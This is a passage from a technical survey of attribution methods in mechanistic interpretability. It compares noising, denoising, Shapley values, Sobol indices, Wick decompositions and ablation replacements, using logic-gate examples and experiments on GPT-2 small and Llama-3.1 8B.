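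Adding pair terms improved the predictions in every setting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. A model with 120 pair terms has more freedom to fit the data than one with 16 single terms, so they also tried 120 randomly chosen three-way terms. The pair terms did better than the three-way terms in all 18 settings.

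The gain was larger in an experiment on steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations. Adding pair terms to the additive fit lowered the unexplained variance from 64 percent to 39 percent and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779. Results within single subjects were mixed. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but it fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and fell slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the accuracies are noisy, and the pairwise model's 137 coefficients can fit some of that noise.

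SAR₁ also depends on the size of the intervention. Subtracting only half of each removed feature lowered it in eight of nine settings, as the curvature formula for small displacements would suggest. SAR₁ usually fell with depth as well. When GPT-2 small copies a name, SAR₁ dropped from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. Rotated features showed the same decline in most comparisons, so part of it is due to late layers having less computation after them. The attention heads that Butler and colleagues removed showed the opposite trend, with accuracy as the score, so the effect of depth may depend on the kind of part removed and the score used.

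## Fourth position: report interactions without dividing them

The fourth position is to report each interaction separately, in the units of the score, next to the single effects. In the two-path example, a researcher would report 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for the pair, without dividing the 3 between A and B. Sobol indices also keep each interaction separate, but squaring removes its sign, and a variance describes a range of states instead of one prompt.

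MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that researchers can't avoid interaction terms by not measuring them. Adding a list of single effects to the baseline gives a prediction of the score, and anyone who uses the list this way assumes that every interaction is zero. For the two paths, the predicted score for the intact model is 3, but the actual score is 6.

The assumption can fail even when every individual effect is close to zero. Suppose a classifier recognises a long sentence as French. Replacing any one word with an English word barely changes its answer, so each word gets a score near zero. Someone who added up these scores would wrongly predict that replacing all the words also barely changes the answer.

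Undivided terms also give more information than shares. From the terms 1, 2 and 3 we can recover all the runs, and then compute the Shapley values, the patching scores or the Sobol indices. The Shapley values 2.5 and 3.5 don't determine the other numbers. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a sentiment classifier applied to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the score when it is the only word present, yet its Shapley value is positive. The pair scores explain the change of sign, since "but" has strongly positive scores with "bad" and with "enjoyable", as one would expect of a word that discounts what comes before it.

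MacLeod and colleagues also propose research into using interactions to monitor deployed models, but they report no experiments on it. Suppose a developer has measured attributions on inputs where people checked the model's behaviour carefully, and finds slightly different ones after deployment. A small rise for one component and a small fall for another are hard to judge. An interaction between components that had never interacted before would be a clearer warning.

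### The generalised Wick decomposition

To report interactions on real activations, we need a definition that works for any function and any reference distribution. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, provide one. Let f(x, y) be the score for two inputs with the actual values x and y, and let X and Y be random values from the reference distribution, such as the activations of two components on a randomly chosen prompt. Two averages of f matter here:

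- J is the average when X and Y come from the same draw, so that any dependence between them remains.
- I is the average when X and Y come from separate, independent draws.

The derivation asks what we would expect f to be if we knew less than both values. If we know neither, the best estimate is J. If we know only x, we can average f(x, Y) over Y, and the excess over I is the effect of x. The effect of y follows in the same way. Whatever these three terms leave unexplained is the interaction:

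W(x, y) = f(x, y) − E_Y f(x, Y) − E_X f(X, y) + 2I − J.

The four terms sum to f(x, y) by construction. If f is a sum, such as x + y, then I = J and W is zero, however strongly X and Y are correlated. The usual Hoeffding formulas, which condition on the known inputs, give a nonzero interaction term for such an f when X and Y are correlated.

For the product f(x, y) = xy, with means μ_X and μ_Y, J is E[XY] and I is μ_X μ_Y. The effect of x is μ_Y(x − μ_X), the effect of y is μ_X(y − μ_Y), and the interaction is

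W(x, y) = (x − μ_X)(y − μ_Y) − Cov(X, Y).

It compares how far x and y depart from their means together with how far they usually do so. Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the actual values are both 1:

| Reference distribution | Constant | x | y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y independent | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| X and Y always equal | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

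Each row sums to 1, the value of the product. In the lower row, the interaction is zero even though the function still multiplies its inputs, because it is not unusual for both inputs to be 1 under that distribution. A zero Wick term therefore doesn't show that a network processes two inputs separately.

With n inputs, there is one term for every group S:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ E[ω_S], summed over all groups S,

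where E averages over the inputs outside S, drawn together from the reference distribution. The functions ω_S follow recursively. Start from ω_∅ = f. For a larger group, take f and subtract, for every smaller subgroup T, the average of ω_T over the inputs that are in S but not in T. Every term except the constant averages to zero over the reference distribution. When f is a product, these are the classical Wick terms, hence the name.

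### Generalised covariance and copied paths

W describes one pair of values. To measure how much two inputs interact on average, MacLeod and colleagues use the difference between the two averages:

K_f(X, Y) = J − I.

For a product, this is the ordinary covariance, so they call it the generalised covariance. It doesn't follow all the usual rules of covariance. For example, multiplying X by a constant need not multiply K_f by the same constant.

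Generalised covariance suits path patching because path patching gives every path its own copy of the input. If all copies receive the same prompt, the network runs normally, and the average score is J. If two copies receive different prompts, drawn independently, the average is I. The generalised covariance of two paths is thus the part of the average score that depends on both paths receiving the same prompt.

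In the earlier network with f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², the two paths into f₁ contribute (2x₃ + x₂)² to the output, where x₂ and x₃ are copies of the input. Suppose each copy is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the copies are always the same, the average contribution is J = (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. If they are independent, it is I = (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5, so the generalised covariance is J − I = 1. For the same paths, the gap between the noising and denoising scores, INT, is 4 when the two prompts differ and 0 when they are the same, so it averages 2 over independently drawn pairs of prompts. In general, this average is 2J − 2I, so the generalised covariance of a component and its bypass is half the average gap between their noising and denoising scores.

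MacLeod and colleagues interpret the knockout experiments of Wang and colleagues as roughly measuring this kind of interaction between the inputs of the name movers and those of the backup heads. The measured interaction was large.

For more than two inputs, the average score splits into one term for each way of partitioning the inputs into blocks, where the inputs in a block share a draw. This is the generalised cumulant decomposition. Three inputs have five partitions, and the term for all three together is

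K_f(X, Y, Z) = E_XYZ − E_X|YZ − E_Y|XZ − E_Z|XY + 2E_X|Y|Z,

where a bar separates inputs that come from independent draws. Each average is easy to estimate by sampling, but the number of partitions grows even faster than the number of groups. Ten inputs have 1,024 groups and 115,975 partitions.

### One expansion behind the methods

When X and Y are independent, J equals I, and the interaction becomes f(x, y) − E_Y f(x, Y) − E_X f(X, y) + I. This is Hoeffding's term, the one behind Sobol indices. When the reference distribution is a single fixed baseline, with values x̃ and ỹ, the averages become single runs:

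W(x, y) = f(x, y) − f(x, ỹ) − f(x̃, y) + f(x̃, ỹ),

which is the Möbius term m(AB). Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, derived one explicit formula that covers both cases. It needs only an operation for each variable that removes the function's dependence on it, such as averaging or fixing a value, and the operations must give the same result in any order.

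Reporting the interaction undivided therefore still requires choosing a reference. If the baseline is full ablation of both paths, the constant is 0, the single effects are 1 and 2, and the interaction is 3. If each path is intact half the time, the constant is 2.25, and for the intact model the single effects are 1.25 and 1.75 and the interaction is 0.75. In both cases the constant and the three terms sum to 6. When the inputs are dependent, how to treat the covariance is also a choice. Fumagalli and colleagues include a decomposition that averages over the missing inputs but uses J throughout. For xy, it adds the covariance to the interaction instead of subtracting it, and subtracts it from each single effect.

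Once we have chosen the terms, many familiar scores are summaries of them. Fumagalli and colleagues sort these scores by how much of the interactions they include. They apply the same scheme to the terms of the output and, for independent inputs, to the variances of Hoeffding's terms. In the language of patching, with the values for path A in brackets, the result is:

| What a part's score includes | From the output | From the variance |
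|---|---|---|
| Its own term | Denoising score (1) | First-order Sobol index (0.301) |
| Its own term and an equal share of each interaction | Shapley value (2.5) | Shapley effect (0.355) |
| Its own term and each interaction in full | Noising score (4) | Total Sobol index (0.410) |

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, three choices determine any score that comes from removing parts: the behaviour to explain (such as an output, a loss or a variance), the way of decomposing the function, and the weights that combine the resulting values. They show that more than two dozen published methods fit this scheme, including some designed without game theory in mind. Two researchers who agree on the behaviour and on what replaces a removed part can therefore disagree only about the weights.

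### Removing several components at once

Researchers rarely stop at scoring single components. They go on to ablate groups, and the same expansion gives the effect of doing so. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write Y(R) for the score when the components in R have their corrupted activations and everything else is clean. For any set C of components,

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ [Y(∅) − Y(M)] + Σ xINT(T),

where M runs over the single components in C and T over its subsets with two or more members. The cross-interaction of a subset is

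xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

The joint effect of noising several components is the sum of the effects of noising each one alone and the cross-interactions of every subset of two or more. In the two-path example, the single effects are 4 and 5 and the cross-interaction is −3, so the joint effect is 6. Each single effect also includes that component's interaction with its own bypass, so even complete data on individual components don't determine what happens when several change together.

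Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such terms on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The score is the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Ablating MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This excess is their cross-interaction. It is positive because the functions of the two MLPs overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing. The cross-interaction of MLP0 and MLP1 is negative, at −0.286, because MLP1 relies on MLP0's output, so ablating MLP0 already disables part of what MLP1 does.

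The sign needs care, because it depends on whether we count the parts kept or the parts removed. Take an AND gate, whose score is 1 if A and B are both intact and 0 otherwise:

| Quantity | A only | B only | A and B | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when these parts are kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Damage when these parts are removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

Both rows describe the same gate, with the same dependence between its parts. The sign reverses only for groups with an even number of members. For an AND gate with three parts, removing any one or more parts does damage of 1, so the three-way term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, the same as when we count the parts kept.

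Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions. INT counts what is kept, so a positive value means that a component and its bypass depend on each other. For two components, xINT counts what is removed, so a negative value means that they depend on each other. The S-inhibition heads have mostly positive INT, and they have negative xINT with each of the heads that detect the repeated name. Both results reflect dependence. The Möbius term m(AB) measures the interaction with all other parts ablated, while xINT measures it with all other parts intact, so with more than two parts they can differ in size as well as sign.

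### Making 2ⁿ terms readable

A complete list has as many terms as there are possible runs, so nobody could learn anything by reading one for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Supporters of interaction methods acknowledge the problem. Fumagalli and colleagues call the full set of terms difficult to interpret, and Butler and colleagues write that interactions are harder to parse than single scores.

MacLeod and colleagues hope that many terms will be zero or negligible. A small example from Gevaert and Saeys shows what this would look like. Three players have scores of 1, 2 and 4 alone, 3, 5 and 7 in pairs, and 8 together. Adding the single scores gives five of these seven numbers. The other two, 7 and 8, are each 1 higher than the sum, because the second and third players interact. The scores therefore reduce to v = a + 2b + 4c + bc, where bc is the only interaction term.

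Language models offer some support, since ProxySPEX needed only about 200 coefficients even for film reviews of 256 to 512 words. But these are Fourier coefficients, and a short list of those can be a long list of Möbius terms. The conversion is

m(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S), summed over all groups S that contain T,

so one Fourier coefficient for a group of ten parts contributes to the Möbius terms of all 1,024 of its subsets.

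The choice of reference matters just as much. Suppose that ten heads can each do a job alone. If a researcher starts from full ablation, every non-empty group of heads has a term of +1 or −1, which makes 1,023 terms. If the researcher starts from the intact model and measures damage, there is only one term, for removing all ten. Backup heads can make a network behave somewhat like this, so sparsity depends partly on how the researcher sets up the measurement. However, Kuo and colleagues proved that some terms are zero under every permitted choice of reference. This is true of a group's term, and of the terms for every larger group containing it, if the function can be written without any term that involves all the group's variables. A complete absence of interaction is therefore a property of the function, but a small interaction may be small only for one reference.

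A list of interactions can also be useful even if no one reads all of it. Butler and colleagues passed their coefficients to an optimiser, which searched for the set of inputs whose joint removal would change the output most. Removing the sets it found changed the output over 20 percent more than removing sets chosen from additive scores.

Another way to shorten the list is to treat a group of components as one part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 others, which leaves a single interaction. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The cross-interaction is −2.52. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so removing them then raises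 the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction reveals this reversal but doesn't identify the heads responsible. Grouping also requires knowing which components belong together, which in this case was known from Wang and colleagues' manual search.

Finally, a researcher can measure many terms at once without separating them. Gevaert and Saeys give the identity

Δ_S v(T) = Σ m(S ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of T,

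where Δ_S v(T) is the interaction of the group S while the parts in T are intact. Four runs are enough to measure how two heads of GPT-2 small interact when the other 142 are intact, and the result is the sum of 2¹⁴² Möbius terms, more than 5 × 10⁴². For someone who wants to know how the two heads interact in the working model, this sum is the relevant quantity, and the separate terms are not needed.

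Such sums can hide terms that cancel. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes little compute but has the same weakness. It involves ablating a set of similar heads together, such as those that attend to the previous token, and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. If the two differ, the heads interact, but the check doesn't identify which ones. If they agree, either the heads don't interact or their interactions add up to roughly zero.

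## Where the methods disagree: AND, OR and parity

In the two-path example, all the methods agree that both paths matter and that B matters more than A. They disagree much more when most of the score comes from interaction. The clearest cases are logic gates, whose output is either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its parts are intact, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate (short for "exclusive or") if exactly one is. All three output 0 when both parts are ablated. The methods then give these scores:

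| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with none, A, B, both intact | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Noising A, B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Denoising A, B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value of A, B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Interaction term | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sobol share of A, B, the pair | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 1 |

The Sobol shares assume that each part stays intact with probability one half.

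### What each score cannot tell apart

Noising gives the parts of an OR gate the same score as parts that do nothing, because corrupting one part has no effect while the other is intact. Denoising does the same to the parts of an AND gate, because restoring one part has no effect while the other is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, whose clean activation already reflects both words. It misses the head because restoring the head alone leaves the neuron with a corrupted version of "Peace".

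The failure on OR gates is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells the story of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock is enough to break the bottle, so it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption.

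The OR column describes both cases, as long as B can respond to the ablation of A. To tell them apart, a researcher can ablate A while freezing B at its activation from the intact run. B still produces the output under overdetermination but not under preemption, where it was inactive in the intact run.

Mueller follows Heimersheim and Nanda in recommending that components be tested in both directions, so that a component counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or restoring it produces the behaviour. This rule finds both parts of an AND gate and of an OR gate, but it can miss all three parts of a mechanism in which any two are enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one part from the intact model changes nothing, and neither does restoring one part alone. All six scores are therefore zero, although restoring all three parts raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value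 gives each part ⅓, because it also covers the runs in which exactly one other part is intact. Mueller acknowledges that only testing every combination is guaranteed to find all the causes.

The Shapley value cannot distinguish AND from OR, because it gives each part ½ in both. In the AND gate, a part's own term is 0 and its half of the interaction adds ½. In the OR gate, its own term is 1 and its half of the interaction subtracts ½. The difference between the gates matters to anyone who plans to remove a part, because removing one lowers the output by 1 in the AND gate but doesn't change it in the OR gate.

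The variance shares of AND and OR are equal only because each part is intact half the time. If each part stays intact 90 percent of the time, the shares of A, B and the pair are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05 for AND, and 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82 for OR. An OR gate fails only when both parts are missing, which is now rare, so most of its variance comes from the interaction. The shares still don't show the sign at any probability, because an AND gate and its negation always have the same shares.

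Guo and colleagues compute a Sobol-style index by changing one component at a time in an otherwise intact run. They square the change in output, average it over prompts, and divide by twice the variance of the output across prompts. Deleting one part of an OR gate gives that part an index of zero, just as noising gives it zero credit, because the other part stays intact. If both parts were ablated at random, each would have a total Sobol index of ⅔.

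In the XOR gate, noising A raises the output by 1, which makes A look harmful, and denoising A also raises it by 1, which makes A look helpful. Both results are correct because the sign of A's effect depends on B, as in the earlier example a − 2ab. The Shapley value of A is 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder reversal in GPT-2 small. Noising one backup head raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 after the name movers are ablated.

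### Interactions that cancel

A part's interactions with different partners can also cancel out. Suppose two later heads read the output of component A. Head B uses it to raise the right answer, and head C uses it to raise the wrong one, so the score is ab − ac. The score is 0 with everything intact, with A removed, and with only A restored. The Shapley value of A is ½ − ½ = 0. Every signed score for A is therefore zero, although neither head can do anything without it. The total Sobol index of A is ½, which shows that A matters but not how. Only the pair terms show that A raises the score through B (+1) and lowers it through C (−1).

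The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are in a similar position, though their effects do not cancel exactly. The name movers depend on them, and so do the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised one negative name mover in the intact model, the logit difference rose by 1.25. When they ablated a single S-inhibition head first, noising the same negative name mover raised it by only 0.62. For the other negative name mover, the increase fell from 0.83 to 0.41.

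The sign of a pair term is ambiguous. The interaction term is −1 both for an OR gate and for the score −ab, where two parts do damage only together. The single terms distinguish the two cases, since both are 0 for −ab and 1 for OR.

A head's overall interaction with the rest of the model, measured as the gap between its noising and denoising scores, hides even more. It is positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for the negative name movers. But the cross-interaction with the S-inhibition heads is negative for the heads that detect the repetition, while it is positive in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover.

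Cancellation can even occur within a single pair, as in the earlier example where any two of three parts are enough. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses the general case, a gate that outputs 1 when at least k of its n parts are intact. For k between 2 and n − 1, two parts complement each other when exactly k − 2 of the others are intact, and duplicate each other when exactly k − 1 are. The Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each number of intact parts, so every pair scores 0. Other indices use different weights and can disagree about the sign. If any two of five parts are enough, they give:

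| Index | Score of each pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −¼ |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | +⅒ |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −⅒ |

The Shapley–Taylor pair scores are positive because no part achieves anything alone, so the single scores are zero and the ten pair scores must add up to the whole output of 1. Tsai and colleagues' example of a team of 11 people shows the same disagreement. If every pair loses 0.1 through friction, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +0.1, while Faith-Shap gives −0.091.

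### Three-way parity

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two bits. Aghilar and colleagues base their case against signed pair scores on the parity of three bits, and replace a missing bit with a random bit instead of a fixed 0.

The input (1, 1, 1) has parity 1. If at least one bit is random, the output is 1 half the time. So v is 1 for the full set and ½ for every other subset, including the empty one. All single and pair terms are zero, and the term for the three bits together is 1 − ½ = ½. For an input whose parity is 0, this term is −½.

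Their conflation theorem describes the pair scores for this three-way interaction. Indices that keep each interaction at its own order give every pair 0, so the pair scores show no trace of it. Indices that project it onto smaller groups, such as the Shapley interaction index, give every pair +¼ or −¼. Three genuine pair interactions of ¼ each would produce the same pair scores. The sign depends on the parity of the input, so a reader who takes positive scores for synergy and negative ones for redundancy would see synergy on half of the inputs and redundancy on the other half, even though the mechanism is the same on all of them. Averaged over all inputs, the pair scores are zero.

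Aghilar and colleagues note that this result is exact for one function and doesn't prove that pair scores always fail. They expect the same problem wherever all interactions involve three or more parts.

The zeros in the theorem also depend on the maximum order. *shapiq* (2024), the software library that Aghilar and colleagues used to compute the competing indices, supports several indices whose scores depend on the largest group they cover. For an input with parity 1, the score of each pair is:

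| Index | Largest group is a pair | Largest group is a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ¼ | ¼ |
| n-Shapley | ¼ | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | ⅙ | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ¼ | 0 |

The theorem lists Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap among the indices that return zero for pairs, but they do so only if they also score triples. The triple then gets ½, and the zeros for the pairs are correct, because no two bits affect the expected output while the third is random. If the scores stop at pairs, all four indices project the three-way term onto the pairs. The theorem is therefore a good argument against stopping at pairs, but a weaker one against signed scores in general.

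### The same function with a fixed baseline

If missing bits become 0 instead of random, the same function has pair interactions. With the input (1, 1, 1), v is 1 when an odd number of bits are intact and 0 otherwise, which gives

v = a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* proves that, for a fixed baseline, only one full list of interactions satisfies four conditions. That list includes the pair terms of −2, so choosing a different interaction index would not explain them away. One condition is that a group of inputs has no interaction if changing them never affects the output while all other inputs are at the baseline. The paper also warns that baseline methods may be unsuitable when no baseline represents the absence of a feature. Parity has no such baseline, because 0 is as much an input value as 1.

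*QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains how the two results fit together. A value function with random replacement is the average of value functions with fixed baselines, so its Shapley values and interaction terms are the averages of the fixed-baseline ones. Of the eight possible baselines, (0, 0, 1) gives the first two bits an interaction of +2, (0, 0, 0) gives them −2, and the other six give them 0, so the average is 0. The three-way term is 4 for the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 0 for all others, so its average is ½.

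The zero baseline also shows that noising and denoising can give a part the same score even when it interacts with other parts. Removing any one bit from the intact input lowers the output from 1 to 0, and restoring any one bit alone raises it from 0 to 1. Both scores are 1, as they would be for a part that works independently. But each bit takes part in two interactions of −2 and one of 4, which add up to zero.

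### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single signed number with a profile of three. For each part, they consider the gain from adding it in every context, where a context is a subset of the other parts. They measure gains as reductions in the model's loss, but for the gates here, gains in output give the same numbers. The profile uses the smallest gain over all contexts, the standalone gain (when every other part is missing) and the largest gain:

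- Uniqueness is the smallest gain, U = g_min.
- Redundancy is the standalone gain minus the smallest, R = g_alone − g_min.
- Synergy is the largest gain minus the standalone gain, S = g_max − g_alone.

The three add up to the largest gain. Each part of the functions in this section has the following profile:

| Function | Smallest, standalone, largest gain | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
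| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two of three | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way parity, random replacement | 0, 0, ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Three-way parity, baseline 0 | −1, 1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The profile separates AND from OR and classifies parity with random replacement as pure synergy. In networks trained on a synthetic task with eight inputs, estimated uniqueness correlated with the known structure at 0.98, and estimated pairwise synergy at 0.91. The rank correlations were only 0.58 and 0.55, which Aghilar and colleagues attribute to ties in the known structure.

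The table also shows two weaknesses. A gate that needs any two of its three parts gets the same profile as an AND gate, even though it still works when any one part is removed. The method misses this redundancy because it counts redundancy only as a drop from the standalone gain, which is already zero here. The profile also depends on the baseline as much as pair scores do. When missing bits are set to 0, three-way parity changes from pure synergy to redundancy with negative uniqueness.

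The smallest and largest gains across contexts are not shares of a total. Both parts of an AND gate have a largest gain of 1, so these gains sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1. The smallest and largest gains also usually come from different contexts, and the profile does not record which ones.

Finding the smallest and largest gains with certainty requires testing all 2ⁿ subsets. A sample of contexts can miss these extremes, so the smallest gain it finds may be too high and the largest too low. Apart from random error, sampling therefore overestimates uniqueness and underestimates redundancy and synergy. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 subsets for ten attention heads, but used 1,000 sampling steps for X-ray images with 196 regions, which have about 10⁵⁹ subsets.

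Random replacement adds a second source of error because each subset's loss must be estimated from many runs. If every estimated loss is within ε of its true value, uniqueness can be off by up to 2ε, and redundancy and synergy by up to 4ε. For a loss between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the worst-case bound requires about 2,100 runs per subset, or 2.2 million in all, to guarantee this accuracy for all 1,024 subsets of ten parts with 95 percent confidence.

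### Properties of the methods

In the table below, a score has an exact counterfactual meaning if a researcher can reproduce it from a few specified runs, without averaging over contexts. The compute figures are for one prompt or pair of prompts and a fixed replacement. N is the number of pairs of random settings used to estimate Sobol indices.

| Method | Sums to the total | Keeps the sign | Exact counterfactual meaning | Separates AND from OR | Cost for n parts |
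|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but OR parts score zero | About n runs |
| Denoising | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but AND parts score zero | About n runs |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes, but opposite effects can cancel | No | No | 2ⁿ runs, or n + 1 per sampled order |
| Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, order 2 | Yes | Yes, but they can disagree on it | Only if n = 2 | Yes | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample |
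| Sobol indices of all groups | Yes, to the variance | No | No | Not if parts are intact half the time | 2ⁿ runs, or N(n + 2) for first-order and total indices |
| Undivided interaction terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ runs for all terms, 4 for one pair |
| Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy | No | Only for uniqueness | Yes, once the extreme contexts are known | Yes | 2ⁿ runs |

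## What replaces a part when it is removed

Three-way parity has no pair interactions if missing bits become random, but strong ones if they become 0. The same choice arises for every component of a language model, because later layers need some vector in place of the one a researcher removes. The replacement determines the scores v(S), so it affects the result before any rule for dividing credit applies.

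### What each replacement measures

Suppose that a component adds 10 + c to the score, where c is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and that nothing else in the model varies. The common replacements then change the score by very different amounts:

| Replacement | Question it answers | Mean squared change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component wrote nothing? | 101 |
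| Mean over prompts | What if it wrote the same thing on every prompt? | 1 |
| Value from a random prompt | What if it responded to some other prompt? | 2 |
| Value from a similar prompt (matched donor) | What if only the details that differ had changed? | 0 if the donor has the same c, 4 if not |
| Optimised constant | How well can the model do without information from it? | 1 |

Only zero ablation removes the constant 10. Researchers should remove it only if they count a constant contribution as part of the behaviour. Replacing the part's value with one from a random prompt causes, on average, twice the squared error of replacing it with the mean, because it takes away one random value and adds another.

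Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information, which can make later layers treat the prompt like a different one. The inserted information can also contradict what the other components carry, producing a state that never occurred in training.

Each of the usual replacements can cause spoofing. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and a later layer squares it, so the result is always 1. Zero and mean ablation both replace the output with 0, which the component never produces, and the result drops to 0. Replacing the output with its value from another prompt leaves the result at 1. Now suppose two components always output the same sign and a later layer multiplies them, so the product is always 1. If we replace one component's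 output with its value from a random prompt, the new value is one the component normally produces, but half the time its sign differs from the other component's and the product becomes −1.

A matched donor makes such contradictions less likely. But it can make the effect of deletion look smaller than it is, because a similar prompt may supply some of the information the researcher meant to remove.

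Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant a\* that minimises

g(a) = the expected loss when the component always outputs a,

where the loss measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values it takes, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Since a constant carries no information about the individual prompt either, Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing.

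By that standard, spoofing causes most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of its loss under zero ablation, 33 percent of its loss under mean ablation, and 18 percent of its loss under resampling. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from ablation using matched prompts that contained other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

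Optimal ablation gives no credit to a component that contributes only something that is the same on every prompt of the task, because a fitted constant can supply it. The best constant for one part also depends on which other parts are missing, so computing v(S) for many groups would require a new optimisation for each group. Li and Janson consider this intractable for search methods that test many candidate circuits.

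### Swapping compared with zeroing

Guo and colleagues used the disagreement between two replacements as a measurement. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 parts, the attention and the MLP of each of its 12 layers, and intervened at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. For each of three tasks (factual recall, IOI and induction), they formed 500 pairs of a prompt and a donor. They drew each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in score and in the amount each layer wrote directly towards the answer.

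For each part, Guo and colleagues computed the index from the previous section, the mean squared change in the score Y divided by 2 Var(Y), where Y is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They computed it once for swapping in another prompt's content (S_swap) and once for zeroing the part (S_zero), then took the difference, δ = S_swap − S_zero. If δ is positive, swapping changes the score more than zeroing does, and they call the part a content channel. If δ is negative, zeroing changes the score more, and they call the part a substrate.

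On factual recall, the first MLP had the largest swap index, 0.181, three to four times that of the next part. Its δ was 0.103. In one example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. Other methods ranked this MLP much lower among the 24 parts: 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits and 13th by AtP\*.

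Guo and colleagues then chose donors that shared either the subject or the relation with the original prompt, to find out which content the part carries. The first MLP's swap index was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 with the same subject and 0.081 with the same relation, so this MLP carries mainly the relation, such as ownership or citizenship. The attention in layer 9 (counting from 0) showed the opposite pattern, with a shared subject lowering the index from 0.067 to 0.014. When they swapped the first MLP again but held the outputs of the late layers at their clean values, 82 percent of the squared effect disappeared, so most of it reaches the output through those layers.

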